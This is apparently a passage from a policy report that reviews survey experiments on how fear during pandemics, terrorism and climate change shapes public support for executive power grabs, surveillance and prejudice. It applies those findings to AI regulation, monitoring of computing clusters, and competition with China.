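In *COVID-19 and Support for Executive Aggrandizement*, Gidengil, Stolle and Bergeron-Boutin (2022) surveyed 2,322 Canadians outside Quebec in May 2020 and found a larger link. Executive aggrandizement is an elected leader's gradual removal of checks on their power. Two months before the survey, the Canadian government had tried and failed to gain the power to tax and spend until the end of 2021 without parliamentary approval.

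Gidengil and colleagues asked people whether a prime minister should shut down an obstructive parliament and govern alone, and whether governments would be more effective if they could ignore people who disagree. They combined the answers into a scale of support for removing checks, from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.27. They also asked how often people had been so anxious about COVID-19 that they could think of nothing else or couldn't carry out their daily activities. Predicted support was 0.21 among people who had never been this anxious and 0.37 among those who often had, after adjusting for age, education, party, money troubles and authoritarian predisposition.

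People who scored one standard deviation higher on anxiety were on average 0.21 standard deviations higher in support, a link more than twice the size of those that Pizarro and colleagues found for perceived risk. But the measure captured incapacitating anxiety, which is far more severe than the concern most people report about AI. Gidengil and colleagues also had no measure of people's anxiety before the pandemic, so they couldn't distinguish people the virus had made anxious from people who are anxious about most things.

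An experiment in Romania and Hungary avoided that problem by randomly choosing which participants to make more afraid. In August 2021, when infections were low, researchers asked half of the participants to recall three things that had frightened them at the peak of the pandemic and to describe the most frightening situation. Those participants felt more afraid and worried about infectious diseases than the others. But they did not score higher on Bizumic and Duckitt's six-item authoritarianism scale and were no more willing to let the executive concentrate power to fight a new outbreak.

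The researchers chose these countries because politicians in both had a record of undermining democratic institutions, so fear seemed especially likely to do harm there. But participants spent an average of only 22 seconds recalling their fears, and the comparison group had lived through the same pandemic. The experiment is good evidence that a brief reminder of an old fear doesn't make people more authoritarian, but weaker evidence about people in the middle of an emergency.

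In *Do pandemics reduce support for democracy?*, Mon and Yamada (2024) surveyed 756 people in Myanmar in June 2022, over a year after a military coup. Participants rated imagined versions of Myanmar in 2023, which varied in whether the country had returned to elected government and whether the pandemic was mild or severe. They preferred democracy by a wide margin at both levels of severity, but the margin was narrower when the pandemic was severe.

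Some of them may have thought that an authoritarian government would act faster against the virus. Or a severe pandemic may have made every scenario look so bad that elections could do less to improve it. Either way, a worse disease did not lead people with recent experience of military rule to prefer it.

### Giving up a legislature to get a policy

The most worrying results from Canada have less to do with anxiety. Gidengil and colleagues described a provincial premier whose legislature opposed the premier's lockdown plan, and asked whether the premier should close the legislature and go ahead. Overall, 39% said yes. Among people who wanted the lockdown to last until there was a vaccine, 86% would have let a premier close the legislature to continue it. Among those who wanted the lockdown to end immediately, 64% would have let a premier do so to reopen businesses.

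The question probably exaggerates people's willingness to do without a legislature. It combined closing the legislature with the lockdown policy and allowed only yes or no, so someone who wanted the policy could not choose it without also accepting the closure.

A conjoint experiment in the same survey separated the two by having respondents choose between imaginary candidates for Parliament. For half of the respondents, some candidates said that a prime minister should shut down Parliament if it obstructed measures against the pandemic. That statement lowered a candidate's chance of being chosen by only 7 percentage points. Wanting the lockdown to continue until deaths fell, instead of ending it at once, raised the chance by 28 points. The table shows the results when one candidate would shut down Parliament and the other would work with it.

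| Who shared the respondent's view on the lockdown | Share choosing the candidate who would shut down Parliament |
|---|---|
| Only the candidate who would work with Parliament | 15% |
| Both candidates | 40% |
| Neither candidate | 43% |
| Only the candidate who would shut down Parliament | 76% |

The other half of respondents saw candidates who would either obey or ignore court rulings, and the results were nearly identical. When the candidates didn't differ on lockdown, most people preferred the one who respected Parliament, but they readily gave up that preference to get the policy they wanted.

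People who wanted to lift the lockdown and people who wanted to keep it were both willing to accept weaker checks to get their preferred policy, so panic doesn't seem to explain the trade. In the question about the premier, anxiety didn't make people more willing to give up the legislature for their preferred policy, though the results for anxiety in the conjoint experiment were mixed. Gidengil and colleagues report that in their pre-pandemic research, partisans would accept weaker checks to get their preferred policy on abortion, though much less readily than for the lockdown, and would not do so for welfare spending. People seem to make this trade when they care intensely about a policy, as they may when facing a deadly threat.

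Strong convictions about AI could have the same effect in people who aren't afraid. Someone certain that AI development must stop this year, or that the country must build the most powerful AI before China does, might excuse a president who bypassed Congress to make it happen.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from wording. In March 2020, Spaniards rated their support for uniting around a strong leader at almost 8 out of 10 on average. Only about a third of people in the eight democracies supported a leader who could ignore parliament and elections, and Canadians averaged 0.27 out of 1 on the scale that mentioned shutting parliament down. The countries and scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but support seems to fall when a question is more explicit about what people would lose. A poll on AI that asked only about "strong leadership" would make far more people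 appear authoritarian than one that mentioned closing Congress.

The results also depend on the method, as they did for terrorism. Fear and authoritarian preferences were positively correlated in Canada and across the 17 countries, but raising the fear of randomly chosen people in Romania and Hungary had no detectable effect on those preferences. Part of the correlation probably arises because people who tend to be anxious also tend to favour unchecked leaders. The Spanish experiment also used random assignment, but its results don't contradict this because it compared one threat with another rather than frightened people with calm ones.

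Timing could explain some of the remaining difference. The positive correlations come from spring and summer 2020, when people were dying in large numbers and governments were taking emergency powers. The experiment in Romania and Hungary took place more than a year later. But Becher and colleagues found no increase in support for autocracy in July 2020, so timing can't explain all of it. No one running these studies made randomly chosen participants more afraid during the first wave and then asked them about closing parliament or defying the courts, which would have settled the matter.

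### How long the shifts lasted

Satisfaction with British democracy rose and fell with the number of deaths over a period of months. Within about 18 months, people in Spain no longer saw the coronavirus as a special reason for strong leadership. In the eight democracies, support for an unchecked leader remained higher until at least late 2021, when the surveys ended. Only the Spanish preference for competence and expertise clearly outlasted the emergency.

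Amat and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because people learned that expertise was more valuable than they had thought, and kept that belief after the danger passed. They suggest that people accepted strong leaders only because of the danger, and so had no reason to keep accepting them once it was over.

This is only partly reassuring about AI, because warnings about AI may not have a recognisable end as a pandemic does. The Spanish figures for climate change may be a better guide, since that danger has no end date either. Agreement that climate change called for a strong leader fell after the first lockdown and then stayed at about 6.4 out of 10 for three years.

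Fear of AI may also push people towards experts less than the pandemic did. During the pandemic, people could turn to public-health scientists who worked for governments and universities. Many leading AI experts work for the companies whose products they warn about, and most Americans distrust those companies' leaders. People who want experts to control AI will therefore need experts they consider independent, which may be partly why independent safety standards appeal to them. If they can't find such experts, they could turn to politicians instead, and the pandemic studies offer little evidence about what they would ask politicians to do.

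## Support for surveillance and limits on civil liberties

A government can read its citizens' messages while still holding elections and keeping parliament open. Surveillance also matters more to AI policy than closing parliament does, because officials have to find a dangerous AI project before they can stop it. Research on how people trade liberty for safety in a crisis often builds on a survey from the months after September 11.

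### What Americans would give up after September 11

*Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) analysed telephone interviews with nearly 1,500 Americans, conducted between November 2001 and January 2002. Respondents answered nine questions by choosing between a position favouring security and one favouring civil liberties, with no middle option. On the general question, about 45% would give up some liberties to fight terrorism and nearly 55% wouldn't. KFF's *Survey on Civil Liberties*, published in November 2001, had found the "vast majority" willing to forgo some liberties. A forced choice is probably a better guide to people's views, because agreeing to give up "some" liberties commits a person to very little.

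Respondents' answers to the general question were a poor guide to their views on specific measures. Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reports that 92% opposed government investigation of non-violent protesters, 82% opposed racial profiling, and 77% opposed searching suspected terrorists without a warrant. Smaller majorities opposed monitoring phone calls and emails (66%) and detaining suspects indefinitely (53%). But 54% supported a national identity card, 60% said schoolteachers should have no right to criticise anti-terrorism policy in class, and 71% would make it a crime to belong to a terrorist organisation.

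Silencing teachers is illiberal because it restricts political speech, while an identity card is merely intrusive. Yet the restriction on teachers was more popular, perhaps because some people thought of it as a rule about how teachers do their job.

People who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, but how much less depended on their trust in the government. People who weren't worried about another terrorist attack took the civil-liberties side about 70% of the time, and trust made almost no difference to their answers. Very worried people took that side only about half the time if they always trusted the federal government, but answered much like the unworried if they never trusted it. More police power makes people safer only if the police use it against terrorists, so someone who expects them to misuse it has little reason to support giving them more, however serious the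 danger.

Davis and Silver also found that African Americans were much less willing to trade liberty for security than white or Latino Americans. Liberals were less willing than conservatives, but the difference was smaller among liberals who perceived a high threat. This matters here because the growth in worry about AI has been among liberals. All of this evidence is correlational, and in *Negative Liberty* Davis disputes the popular view that fear simply made Americans accept fewer freedoms.

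### A warning about COVID-19 in six countries

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, by Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, draws on about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries during the pandemic, between March 2020 and January 2021. To test cause and effect, the researchers also ran an experiment in spring 2020 in six of those countries, including the United States, Britain and South Korea. Half of the participants saw an explanation of how fast an unchecked epidemic grows, photographs of overwhelmed hospitals, and graphics showing how social distancing could keep the number of patients manageable. The other half saw none of this.

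The message made people more worried about health and more willing to give up liberties. To estimate the effect of the worry itself, Alsan and colleagues divided the message's effect on each answer by its effect on worry. Each estimate is for a rise in worry of one standard deviation, but the message raised worry by only 0.128 standard deviations, so the effect of seeing the message was about an eighth of the estimate. For willingness to sacrifice one's own rights, the estimate was 16 percentage points and the message's effect was about 2 (16 × 0.128).

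The table shows both sets of figures and a separate estimate that used weekly changes in local COVID-19 deaths as the source of worry. All figures are in percentage points.

| Willing to | Effect of one standard deviation of worry (experiment) | Approximate effect of seeing the message | Effect of one standard deviation of worry (local deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice own rights | 16.0 | 2.0 | 10.5 |
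| Relax privacy protections | 20.3 | 2.6 | 12.9 |
| Let the government control the media | 21.1 | 2.7 | 17.4 |
| Suspend democratic procedures | 13.8 | 1.8 | 22.9 |

The experimental estimate for suspending democratic procedures narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. When Alsan and colleagues combined related questions into indexes, worry had an effect of 0.65 standard deviations on both willingness to curtail democratic rights and willingness to sacrifice privacy. In a separate study, people's answers correlated with whether they chose to give $1,000 of the researchers' money to groups that defend privacy and press freedom, suggesting that the answers reflect real preferences.

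The message explained why restrictions work as well as worrying people, so some participants may have accepted restrictions because the explanation convinced them. Dividing by the change in worry would then exaggerate the effect of worry. But support for restrictions on movement, which the message did most to justify, didn't detectably change. The estimates based on local deaths were also similar on average, and they don't depend on people being told why social distancing works.

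### Who was least willing

In the in-depth survey, people in the bottom quarter of incomes were 14 percentage points less willing to sacrifice their rights than those in the top quarter, and people without a college degree were 7 points less willing than graduates. Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans, even though the virus hit Black communities especially hard. South Koreans who had fled the North during the Korean War, or whose close relatives had, were much less willing than other South Koreans.

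Alsan and colleagues connect the reluctance of Black Americans to their long struggle for those rights. A simpler possibility is that people who have known officials to abuse their powers expect it to happen again. This may also apply to South Koreans with ties to the North. Both explanations fit the result on trust after September 11.

Willingness was highest in China, at over 80%, and lowest in Japan, at 42%, with the United States at about 61%. It fell in most places between March and mid-June 2020 as cases and worry declined.

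### Fear and distrust in Europe

Opinion can also change within weeks. *The fragility of democratic freedoms in the Covid-19 pandemic*, by Vasilopoulos, McAvay and colleagues, reports that French respondents' opposition to using mobile phones to track infected people fell from 66% in mid-March 2020 to 46% a week later and 38% three weeks after that. The research covered 11,405 people in France, Italy, Austria, Germany and Britain between March and December 2020, and asked about phone surveillance and about curfews with police and army checks.

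About half of the respondents answered more than once, so the researchers could compare each person's answers over time. This rules out the explanation that people who are anxious by temperament also tend to like strict rules, which the Canadian survey on closing parliament could not rule out. When people became more afraid of COVID-19, they became more supportive of both measures. Full support rose by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points between the lowest level of fear and the highest. Anger and hope made little difference. The method can't rule out influences that change at the same time as fear, such as a news report that both frightens viewers and persuades them that a curfew would help.

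Fear had the largest effect on people who distrusted their government. Among calm people, those who distrusted it were much less likely to accept curfews and phone surveillance than those who trusted it, but this gap shrank as fear rose. Vasilopoulos and colleagues write that fear made trust irrelevant to both measures. Their estimates show this for curfews, but for phone surveillance the gap only narrowed.

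A later experiment in Italy produced a similar result. In January 2022, Casiraghi, Curini and Nai (2025, *I trust you, but I'm scared!*) asked 1,000 people to rate the legitimacy of measures against an imagined pandemic, climate crisis or terrorist threat. The measures included cameras in public places and control of text messages. People who trusted parliament gave higher ratings, except among the most anxious third, where trust made no significant difference. The type of crisis hardly affected the ratings, but they were slightly higher when the crisis was severe (0.49 out of 1) than when it was moderate (0.45).

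A sense of threat made trust matter more among Americans in 2001, whereas fear made it matter less among Europeans during the pandemic. This may be partly because the American survey asked how concerned people were about another attack, while the European ones asked about fear or anxiety. Far fewer Americans felt afraid or anxious than concerned at the time. The policies also differed. Wiretaps and detention are aimed at suspects, and someone who distrusts the police may worry about becoming one, whereas a curfew applies to everybody.

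If AI resembles the American case, widespread distrust of politicians will limit support for surveillance. That seems more likely for now, since polls about AI mostly find concern rather than intense fear. A disaster that made people intensely afraid could lead them to support surveillance despite their distrust.

### Choosing between whole policies

None of these studies were designed to distinguish illiberal measures from merely intrusive ones. *Support for liberal democracy in times of crisis* (Arceneaux, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) did so in four preregistered experiments with 9,587 people in the United States and Britain.

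The first two were conjoint experiments in May 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, with 1,450 Americans and 1,750 Britons. People chose between two packages of measures against the virus. Each package combined rules on matters such as distancing, masks, phone tracing, protests, the press and elections, and named a politician or health expert who proposed it. The table shows how some of the measures affected support for a package.

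| Measure in the package | Type | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory distancing | Intrusive | More support | More support |
| Compulsory masks | Intrusive | No clear effect | Less support |
| Compulsory phone tracing | Intrusive | Less support | Slightly more support |
| Detention without appeal for breaking the rules | Illiberal | Less support | Less support |
| Banning news that contradicts officials | Illiberal | Less support | Less support |
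| Banning all protests | Illiberal | Less support | As popular as allowing distanced protests |
| Postponing elections | Illiberal | Less support | No clear effect |

Americans resisted all four illiberal measures. Britons defended the press and the right to appeal, but they were no more put off by a ban on protests than by a rule that protesters keep their distance. Britain was in lockdown at the time, and people there tended to favour existing government policy. British election dates are also less fixed than American ones, so a delay may have seemed less alarming.

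The effects were small. Arceneaux and colleagues had predicted that people would accept more illiberal measures if their own party proposed them, but they hadn't predicted which measures people would reject.

### Endorsements from parties and experts

People preferred packages from their own party, and in the United States a health expert's endorsement also raised support slightly. But a party's backing mostly increased its supporters' preference for the liberal options, such as allowing distanced protests or a critical press. The British ban on protests was the only illiberal measure that clearly gained support this way. Proposals from the opposing party lost support, especially when they were illiberal.

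The other two experiments, in July 2020, used more realistic proposals. Britons and Americans read that a politician from one of the parties or a health expert wanted to ban protests because of the virus. The protests were either for or against Black Lives Matter, a movement against racism and police violence that was then holding mass protests. Support for the ban didn't noticeably depend on who proposed it or which side was protesting. Americans also read about postponing that November's presidential election until it was safe to vote in person. Attributing the idea to the Trump administration didn't change Republicans' support for it, and attributing it to health experts didn't change anyone's.

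Arceneaux and colleagues conclude that endorsements can increase support for illiberal measures, but their evidence is thin. In the Canadian experiments on closing parliament, people made much larger concessions when they got the lockdown policy they wanted in return. People seem less willing to accept such measures because of a party label than in exchange for a policy they already care about.

In July, support for banning protests was relatively high in both countries, but support for postponing the election indefinitely was low, averaging 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.25 among Democrats and 0.36 among Republicans). In May, Americans had rejected protest bans when the alternative was a protest with distancing. They may have been readier to accept a ban in July because that compromise wasn't an option.

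### The Austrian experiment

Werner and Heinisch (2024), in *Democracy Amid Pandemic*, ran a similar experiment with 1,200 Austrians in September 2020, when infections were low. Participants imagined that the disease had surged out of control and chose between packages of government measures. Requiring people to have a tracking app or chip to move freely made a package about 15 percentage points less likely to be chosen, as did isolating old and vulnerable people indefinitely. Harsher punishments, combined with a call to report rule-breakers to the authorities, made a package 9 points less likely to be chosen.

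On average, participants were indifferent to the most sweeping option, in which the government put effectiveness ahead of the constitution. People who distrusted the government were less likely to choose a package that included this option, but it made no difference to those who trusted the government. Werner and Heinisch suggest that people reject a measure when they can picture how it would affect them, and that few can picture the effects of setting aside a constitution. If so, the public may resist a specific surveillance programme but do little to stop a government from giving itself the general power to create one.

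People whose health or finances had suffered in the pandemic chose much the same packages as everyone else, except that those who felt their health had suffered badly didn't mind the call to report rule-breakers. This is weak evidence about fear, because people can suffer from a pandemic without being afraid of it. Werner and Heinisch count phone tracking as illiberal, whereas Arceneaux and colleagues count it as intrusive. This report classifies tracking by whether voters and courts can end it and limit what officials do with the records.

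### How fear can raise support for everything at once

Fear increased support for curfews and phone surveillance in five European countries, and worry increased willingness to give up privacy and press freedom in Alsan and colleagues' experiment. Yet Arceneaux and colleagues found that neither people afraid of COVID-19 nor those high in authoritarianism were more likely to choose illiberal packages. These results are compatible if fear increases support for every kind of restriction by about the same amount.

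Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate each measure from 0 to 10 and support anything they rate above 5.

| Level of fear | Compulsory distancing | Ban on protests |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4 | 2 |
| Afraid | 6 | 4 |
| Terrified | 8 | 6 |

Fear could increase support for several restrictions without changing which one people prefer. If people prefer distancing to another restriction however afraid they are, an experiment that asks them to choose between the two would show no effect of fear, even if fear made them more favourable to both. Arceneaux and colleagues also asked participants to rate the packages they chose between. People who were more afraid or more authoritarian gave higher ratings to restrictions in general, but not to illiberal ones in particular. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers measured fear rather than raising it at random. Alsan and colleagues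 did vary worry at random. They found equal effects on attitudes to privacy and democratic rights, which fits the same pattern, but no effect on attitudes to movement restrictions, which doesn't.

This is less worrying than a specific preference for illiberal measures would be, but fear can still do harm. In the table, moderately fearful people support only distancing, while terrified people also support the ban on protests. If the only alternative to the ban were doing nothing, a frightened public might accept it, even though it would have preferred something milder.

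### Monitoring computing clusters or conversations

A government that wants to detect dangerous uses of AI could monitor large computing clusters, the collections of specialised chips on which companies train frontier models. Operators would report how many chips they run and how much computation each training run uses, and inspectors would check the reports. Or the government could monitor what individuals ask AI systems, by making companies search users' conversations and pass suspicious ones to the police.

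Monitoring computing clusters would burden only a few companies. Conversations with AI systems are much more sensitive, since people ask about their illnesses, their marriages and whom to vote for. If officials could read them without a warrant, people might stop asking about politics. A narrower scheme might be tolerable, such as one in which a company's software flags requests for help with a biological weapon and the police need a judge's approval to learn who made them.

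Monitoring of AI training could become monitoring of users, because the data centres that train models can also run the services that answer users' questions. A law that let inspectors examine everything in a data centre would give them access to users' conversations. To prevent this, the law would have to limit inspectors to measuring computation.

Evidence from earlier crises suggests that monitoring conversations would start out less popular than monitoring computing clusters. Two-thirds of Americans opposed monitoring of calls and emails even in the months after September 11, and both Americans and Austrians disliked compulsory phone tracking. Most people will never own a cluster, so they have less reason to expect to be inspected. Suppose 65% supported monitoring clusters and 25% supported monitoring conversations. A warning as effective as Alsan and colleagues' message would add 2 or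 3 points to each, leaving support for monitoring conversations well short of a majority.

An actual disaster could have a much larger effect, as the French figures on phone tracking suggest, and the kind of disaster would influence which measures people supported. Inspecting computing clusters would seem the obvious remedy if a company lost control of a model during training, whereas people would want chatbot conversations monitored if a terrorist had used a chatbot to help plan an attack.

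A survey experiment could use the same contrast to test whether fear makes people support surveillance even when it offers little protection. Researchers would warn half of the participants only about models escaping control during training, then ask everyone whether they support reading people's conversations and inspecting computing clusters. Reading conversations would do little to prevent such an escape. If the warning increased support for both measures equally, people would probably be reacting to fear rather than choosing the measure that would make them safer.

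## Hostility toward minorities and foreign rivals

A government can keep its courts and elections and still treat some groups much worse than others, often because voters want it to. Group-based control theory predicts that people who feel powerless may turn against outsiders who have nothing to do with the danger, so fear of AI could increase hostility toward minorities even though an AI system has no nationality. The research on terrorism gives less reason to expect this, because hostility was strongest toward groups that people associate with the attackers. Climate change is the closest case to AI that researchers have tested, because it is also an enormous danger with no human enemy.

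### The first experiments on climate change

In 2012, Immo Fritsche and colleagues reported that reminders of climate change made Germans and Britons more supportive of authoritarian aggression and more hostile to "dangerous" groups such as drug dealers and violent offenders. *The Effect of Climate Change Threat on Public Attitudes*, by Shanaah, Fritsche and Osmundsen, describes the effect on attitudes to these groups as large. But it was measured in only 55 university students, and so small a study may well have exaggerated it. Disliking violent offenders is also very different from disliking an ethnic minority.

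Uenal, Sidanius and colleagues (2021), in *Climate change threats increase modern racism*, measured prejudice more directly, in two preregistered experiments with 1,031 people in the United States and Britain. People who learned about consequences of climate change such as wildfires, floods and scarce resources scored higher on modern racism, which is prejudice expressed indirectly, for instance by saying that minorities demand too much. They also saw other groups as more threatening. These effects depended on people's social dominance orientation, or preference for group hierarchy, which the researchers had measured two years before the first experiment. Information about threats from other groups also made climate change seem more threatening, so alarm about one subject may increase alarm about an unrelated one, and vice versa.

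Comparisons of whole societies fit this pattern. *Could climate change fuel the rise of right wing nationalism*, published in The Conversation, describes research on 86 historical societies, 25 modern nations and the 50 American states. The researchers proposed that environmental threats lead societies to enforce stricter norms, and that stricter societies are more prejudiced. They report consistent results, but societies that face many floods and famines also differ from others in many other respects. Norms that took generations to form are also a poor guide to the short-term effects of a news report.

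### Three British experiments

Fritsche's early result did not hold up in a much larger test that Fritsche helped to run. Shanaah and colleagues recruited 616, 587 and 535 white British adults for three preregistered experiments between 2020 and 2023. About half the participants read 18 facts about how climate change would affect Britain, such as a large increase in deaths from heat, and said whether they had known them. They also saw a map of areas that rising seas would threaten by 2050. The rest read 18 facts about matters such as Britain's rivers, birds and economy, and saw a map of national parks. After answering some questions about mood and sleep, everyone rated a list of social groups from 1 to 10.

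People who read the warnings scored about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations higher on negative emotions, but their opinions of minorities hardly changed. In the first experiment, the average rating of Muslims and Pakistanis was 6.03 among people who read the warnings and 5.96 among the rest. In the second, the averages were 5.85 and 5.96, respectively. None of the experiments found a reliable average effect on attitudes to any minority, on support for refugees fleeing climate change, or on attitudes to the dangerous groups from the 2012 research.

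The test on dangerous groups was weak because people already rated them at about 2 out of 10, which left little room for the ratings to fall. Ratings of Muslims and Pakistanis had plenty of room to fall, since they were near the middle of the scale. So people can become noticeably more distressed about a huge threat without becoming more hostile to minorities on average.

### People who thought their country could do little

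The warnings had an average effect of zero, but reactions differed with how far people believed that Britain could deal with climate change. Shanaah and colleagues call this belief national climate efficacy, a form of collective efficacy. The warnings lowered ratings of Muslims and Pakistanis among people who doubted Britain's ability, but tended to raise them among people who were confident in it.

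In the first experiment, the estimated effect of the warnings on these ratings was −1.63 + 0.32*E*, where *E* is the person's confidence in the country, from 1 to 7. The table shows the effects calculated from this equation, and from the equivalent ones for the other two experiments, at different levels of confidence, in points on the 10-point rating scale.

| Experiment | Low confidence (*E* = 2) | Middling confidence (*E* = 4) | High confidence (*E* = 6) |
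|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, 616 people | −0.99 | −0.35 | +0.29 |
| 2021, 587 people | −1.19 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| 2023, 535 people | −0.63 | +0.11 | +0.85 |

The larger drops apply to few people. The drop was statistically reliable only for people with confidence scores below 2.7 in the first experiment and below 3.4 in the second, and it wasn't reliable at any score in the third. If confidence followed a bell curve, about 5% of the first sample and 17% of the second would score below those cutoffs.

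The pattern appeared in all three experiments, but only just. If confidence made no difference, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance between 2% and 5% of the time in each experiment, and researchers conventionally dismiss anything above 5%. Shanaah and colleagues also departed from their preregistered plans by concentrating on Muslims and Pakistanis, and being free to choose the groups later makes a chance finding more likely. They had planned to average the ratings of ten groups in the first experiment. For the third, they had considered combining Muslims with Arabs, whose ratings turned out to show no reliable pattern.

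Shanaah and colleagues argue that people turned against Muslims and Pakistanis because they see these groups as weakening national unity. Participants in the third experiment rated Muslims lower for unity than any other ethnic or religious minority, but they rated refugees and illegal immigrants lower still. People did not consistently turn against those two groups, so the theory doesn't explain very well who became a target.

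The researchers didn't assign confidence at random, so people who thought Britain could do little may have differed in other ways. General pessimism is an unlikely explanation, because the third experiment also measured confidence in humanity's response to climate change and in Britain's ability to deal with other problems, and neither made a difference. Even so, nobody has shown that raising people's confidence in their country would make them less hostile.

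If the pattern is real, it might be stronger for AI in countries that don't develop frontier models. The British government can close a coal-fired power station, but most of the companies that develop these models are American or Chinese. Britons who hear that such a model could kill them may reasonably doubt that their government can do much about it.

### Anger at leaders and hostility toward nonconformists

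Experiments on climate change have also tested whether threat affects people with an authoritarian predisposition differently. For *The effects of communicating climate change threat*, Spaiser, Dunn and colleagues (2024) showed 570 British residents one of two videos. In the Greenpeace video, people in coastal Wales described how they would lose their villages to the sea. The other video explained how greenhouse gases trap heat.

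The Greenpeace video raised average anger about climate change from 64 to 72 out of 100. It increased people's willingness to act on climate change, for example by campaigning or buying second-hand goods, but only to the extent that it made them angry. The video had no average effect on authoritarian attitudes, though it raised them slightly among people with an authoritarian predisposition.

Spaiser and colleagues suggest that people who value obedience are uncomfortable being angry with their own leaders, so they suppress that anger and redirect it at people who don't conform. The experiment offers little support for this explanation. The video made people with an authoritarian predisposition angrier about climate change, and the increase was not reliably different from everyone else's. The estimated link from predisposition through anger to authoritarian attitudes was about 0.001 in size,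 compared with 0.279 for the direct link. The attitude scale measured obedience and attachment to tradition as well as aggression, and had no questions about hostility to any particular minority.

The basic finding has more support than the explanation for it. In a YouGov experiment with 1,967 people, *Authoritarian Reactive Climate Anger Displacement Effect (ARCADE)* again found that climate threat could strengthen authoritarianism among people predisposed to it. The threat did not move them to climate action, and it could make them favour obstructing climate policy. If warnings about AI have the same effect, they could make some people more authoritarian and less willing to regulate AI. Critics who expect frightened people to demand sweeping controls on AI have not usually considered this possibility.

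Researchers disagree about who reacts most to climate threat, much as Stenner and Hetherington disagree about threat in general. When Shanaah and colleagues re-examined their first experiment, they found that the pattern came from people who scored below average on right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), social dominance orientation and identification with the United Kingdom. That is almost the opposite of what Spaiser and colleagues found, and it is hard to reconcile with the role of social dominance in Uenal and colleagues' experiments.

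### Punishing polluters

Some of the disagreement may depend on which groups researchers ask about. In a survey experiment, *Becoming authoritarian for the greater good?* (2022) measured how much 2,991 people in Germany and Spain agreed with four authoritarian statements. One group read general versions, including that society should severely punish people who break its rules and make "troublemakers and dissenters" feel unwanted. A second group read versions about climate change, which targeted polluters and people who deny climate change, and a third read versions about COVID-19.

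On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement in Spain was 4.46 with the general statements and 4.89 with the climate statements. In Germany the averages were 4.42 and 4.57, a difference that was reliable only after adjusting for people's authoritarian disposition and trust in science. In both countries, only people low in authoritarian disposition agreed more with the climate statements than with the general ones. Germans high in authoritarian disposition agreed less with the climate statements.

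The two groups judged different targets, so the experiment can't show that thinking about climate change makes people more authoritarian in general. But it suggests that people who normally dislike harsh treatment of dissenters make exceptions for those they blame for a disaster. With AI, the targets might be company executives or commentators who call the danger imaginary, and treating those commentators as outcasts would be intolerance of dissent.

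Anger may be more likely than fear to affect views on immigration. Marginal Revolution's *Emotions and Policy Views* (2025) describes two American experiments in which videos that provoked negative emotions increased support for restricting immigration and protecting domestic industry from foreign competition. The videos also increased support for redistribution and climate policies, so they didn't simply push people to the right. Anger had a much stronger effect than fear. People who are angry at AI companies might therefore become less welcoming to immigrants, even though immigrants aren't to blame.

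### Competition with China

For Americans thinking about AI, the most obvious outgroup is a rival country. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025. At first, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons for the US military and 48% opposed it. When asked to suppose that another country was developing such weapons, 53% were in support, and strong support rose from 12% to 25%. The question, as Axios reports it, did not name China.

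The result shows how much a rival can change what Americans want from AI policy. Someone who opposes a dangerous technology may support it if only a rival would have it otherwise, and can do so without hating the rival country's people.

Most Americans also want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The same share gave at least 6 for how concerned they would be if China became the leader. People more familiar with AI thought American leadership more important, but they were no more or less worried about China. RAND concludes that this worry comes from a broader sense of competition with China and not from fear of AI. That may be right, but familiarity with chatbots and self-driving cars is a poor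 measure of fear, because people who use chatbots every day and people who have heard about AI only from alarming news reports can both be afraid of future AI.

An older experiment tested whether messages about an arms race could change people's minds. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes this experiment, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. Everyone read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

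- The first urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior national security official.
- The second warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone.

Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It lowered agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, by 27% according to GovAI. The appeal to stay ahead of China changed little. The Hawking article contained almost the same warning as the Musk article, so the difference in their effects may come from the speaker or from chance. The comparison group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment couldn't show how people react when they first hear about the race.

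People's answers on military investment were almost unrelated to their answers on cooperating with China (*r* = −0.05). Many respondents evidently didn't see the two as alternatives, although a government may have to choose between them.

Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that, when made to choose, a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned this risk. In a survey by the same pollster a year earlier, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

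Answers to the Gallup question on weapons show that this preference for safety has limits. A country that falls behind in weapons could lose a war, which is more serious than losing some money and prestige because of stricter rules for AI companies. If politicians persuaded the public that every advance in AI was a military advance, support for stricter rules might fall.

### Anti-Chinese prejudice

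Some rhetoric about competition with China goes far beyond economics. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, telling Wall Street analysts "we are at war with China". War is a far more familiar excuse for emergency powers than fear of AI, which Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel warns could lead to tyranny.

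*Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) argues that talk of an AI arms race with China carries anti-Chinese racial rhetoric. The title refers to the "yellow peril", a nineteenth-century racist idea that East Asian peoples endangered the West. McInerney also connects the arms race to political scientist Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations", the theory that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between cultures. On this view, someone who hears that "the Chinese" must not win may come to see a whole people as the enemy, including Chinese Americans with no connection to the Chinese government.

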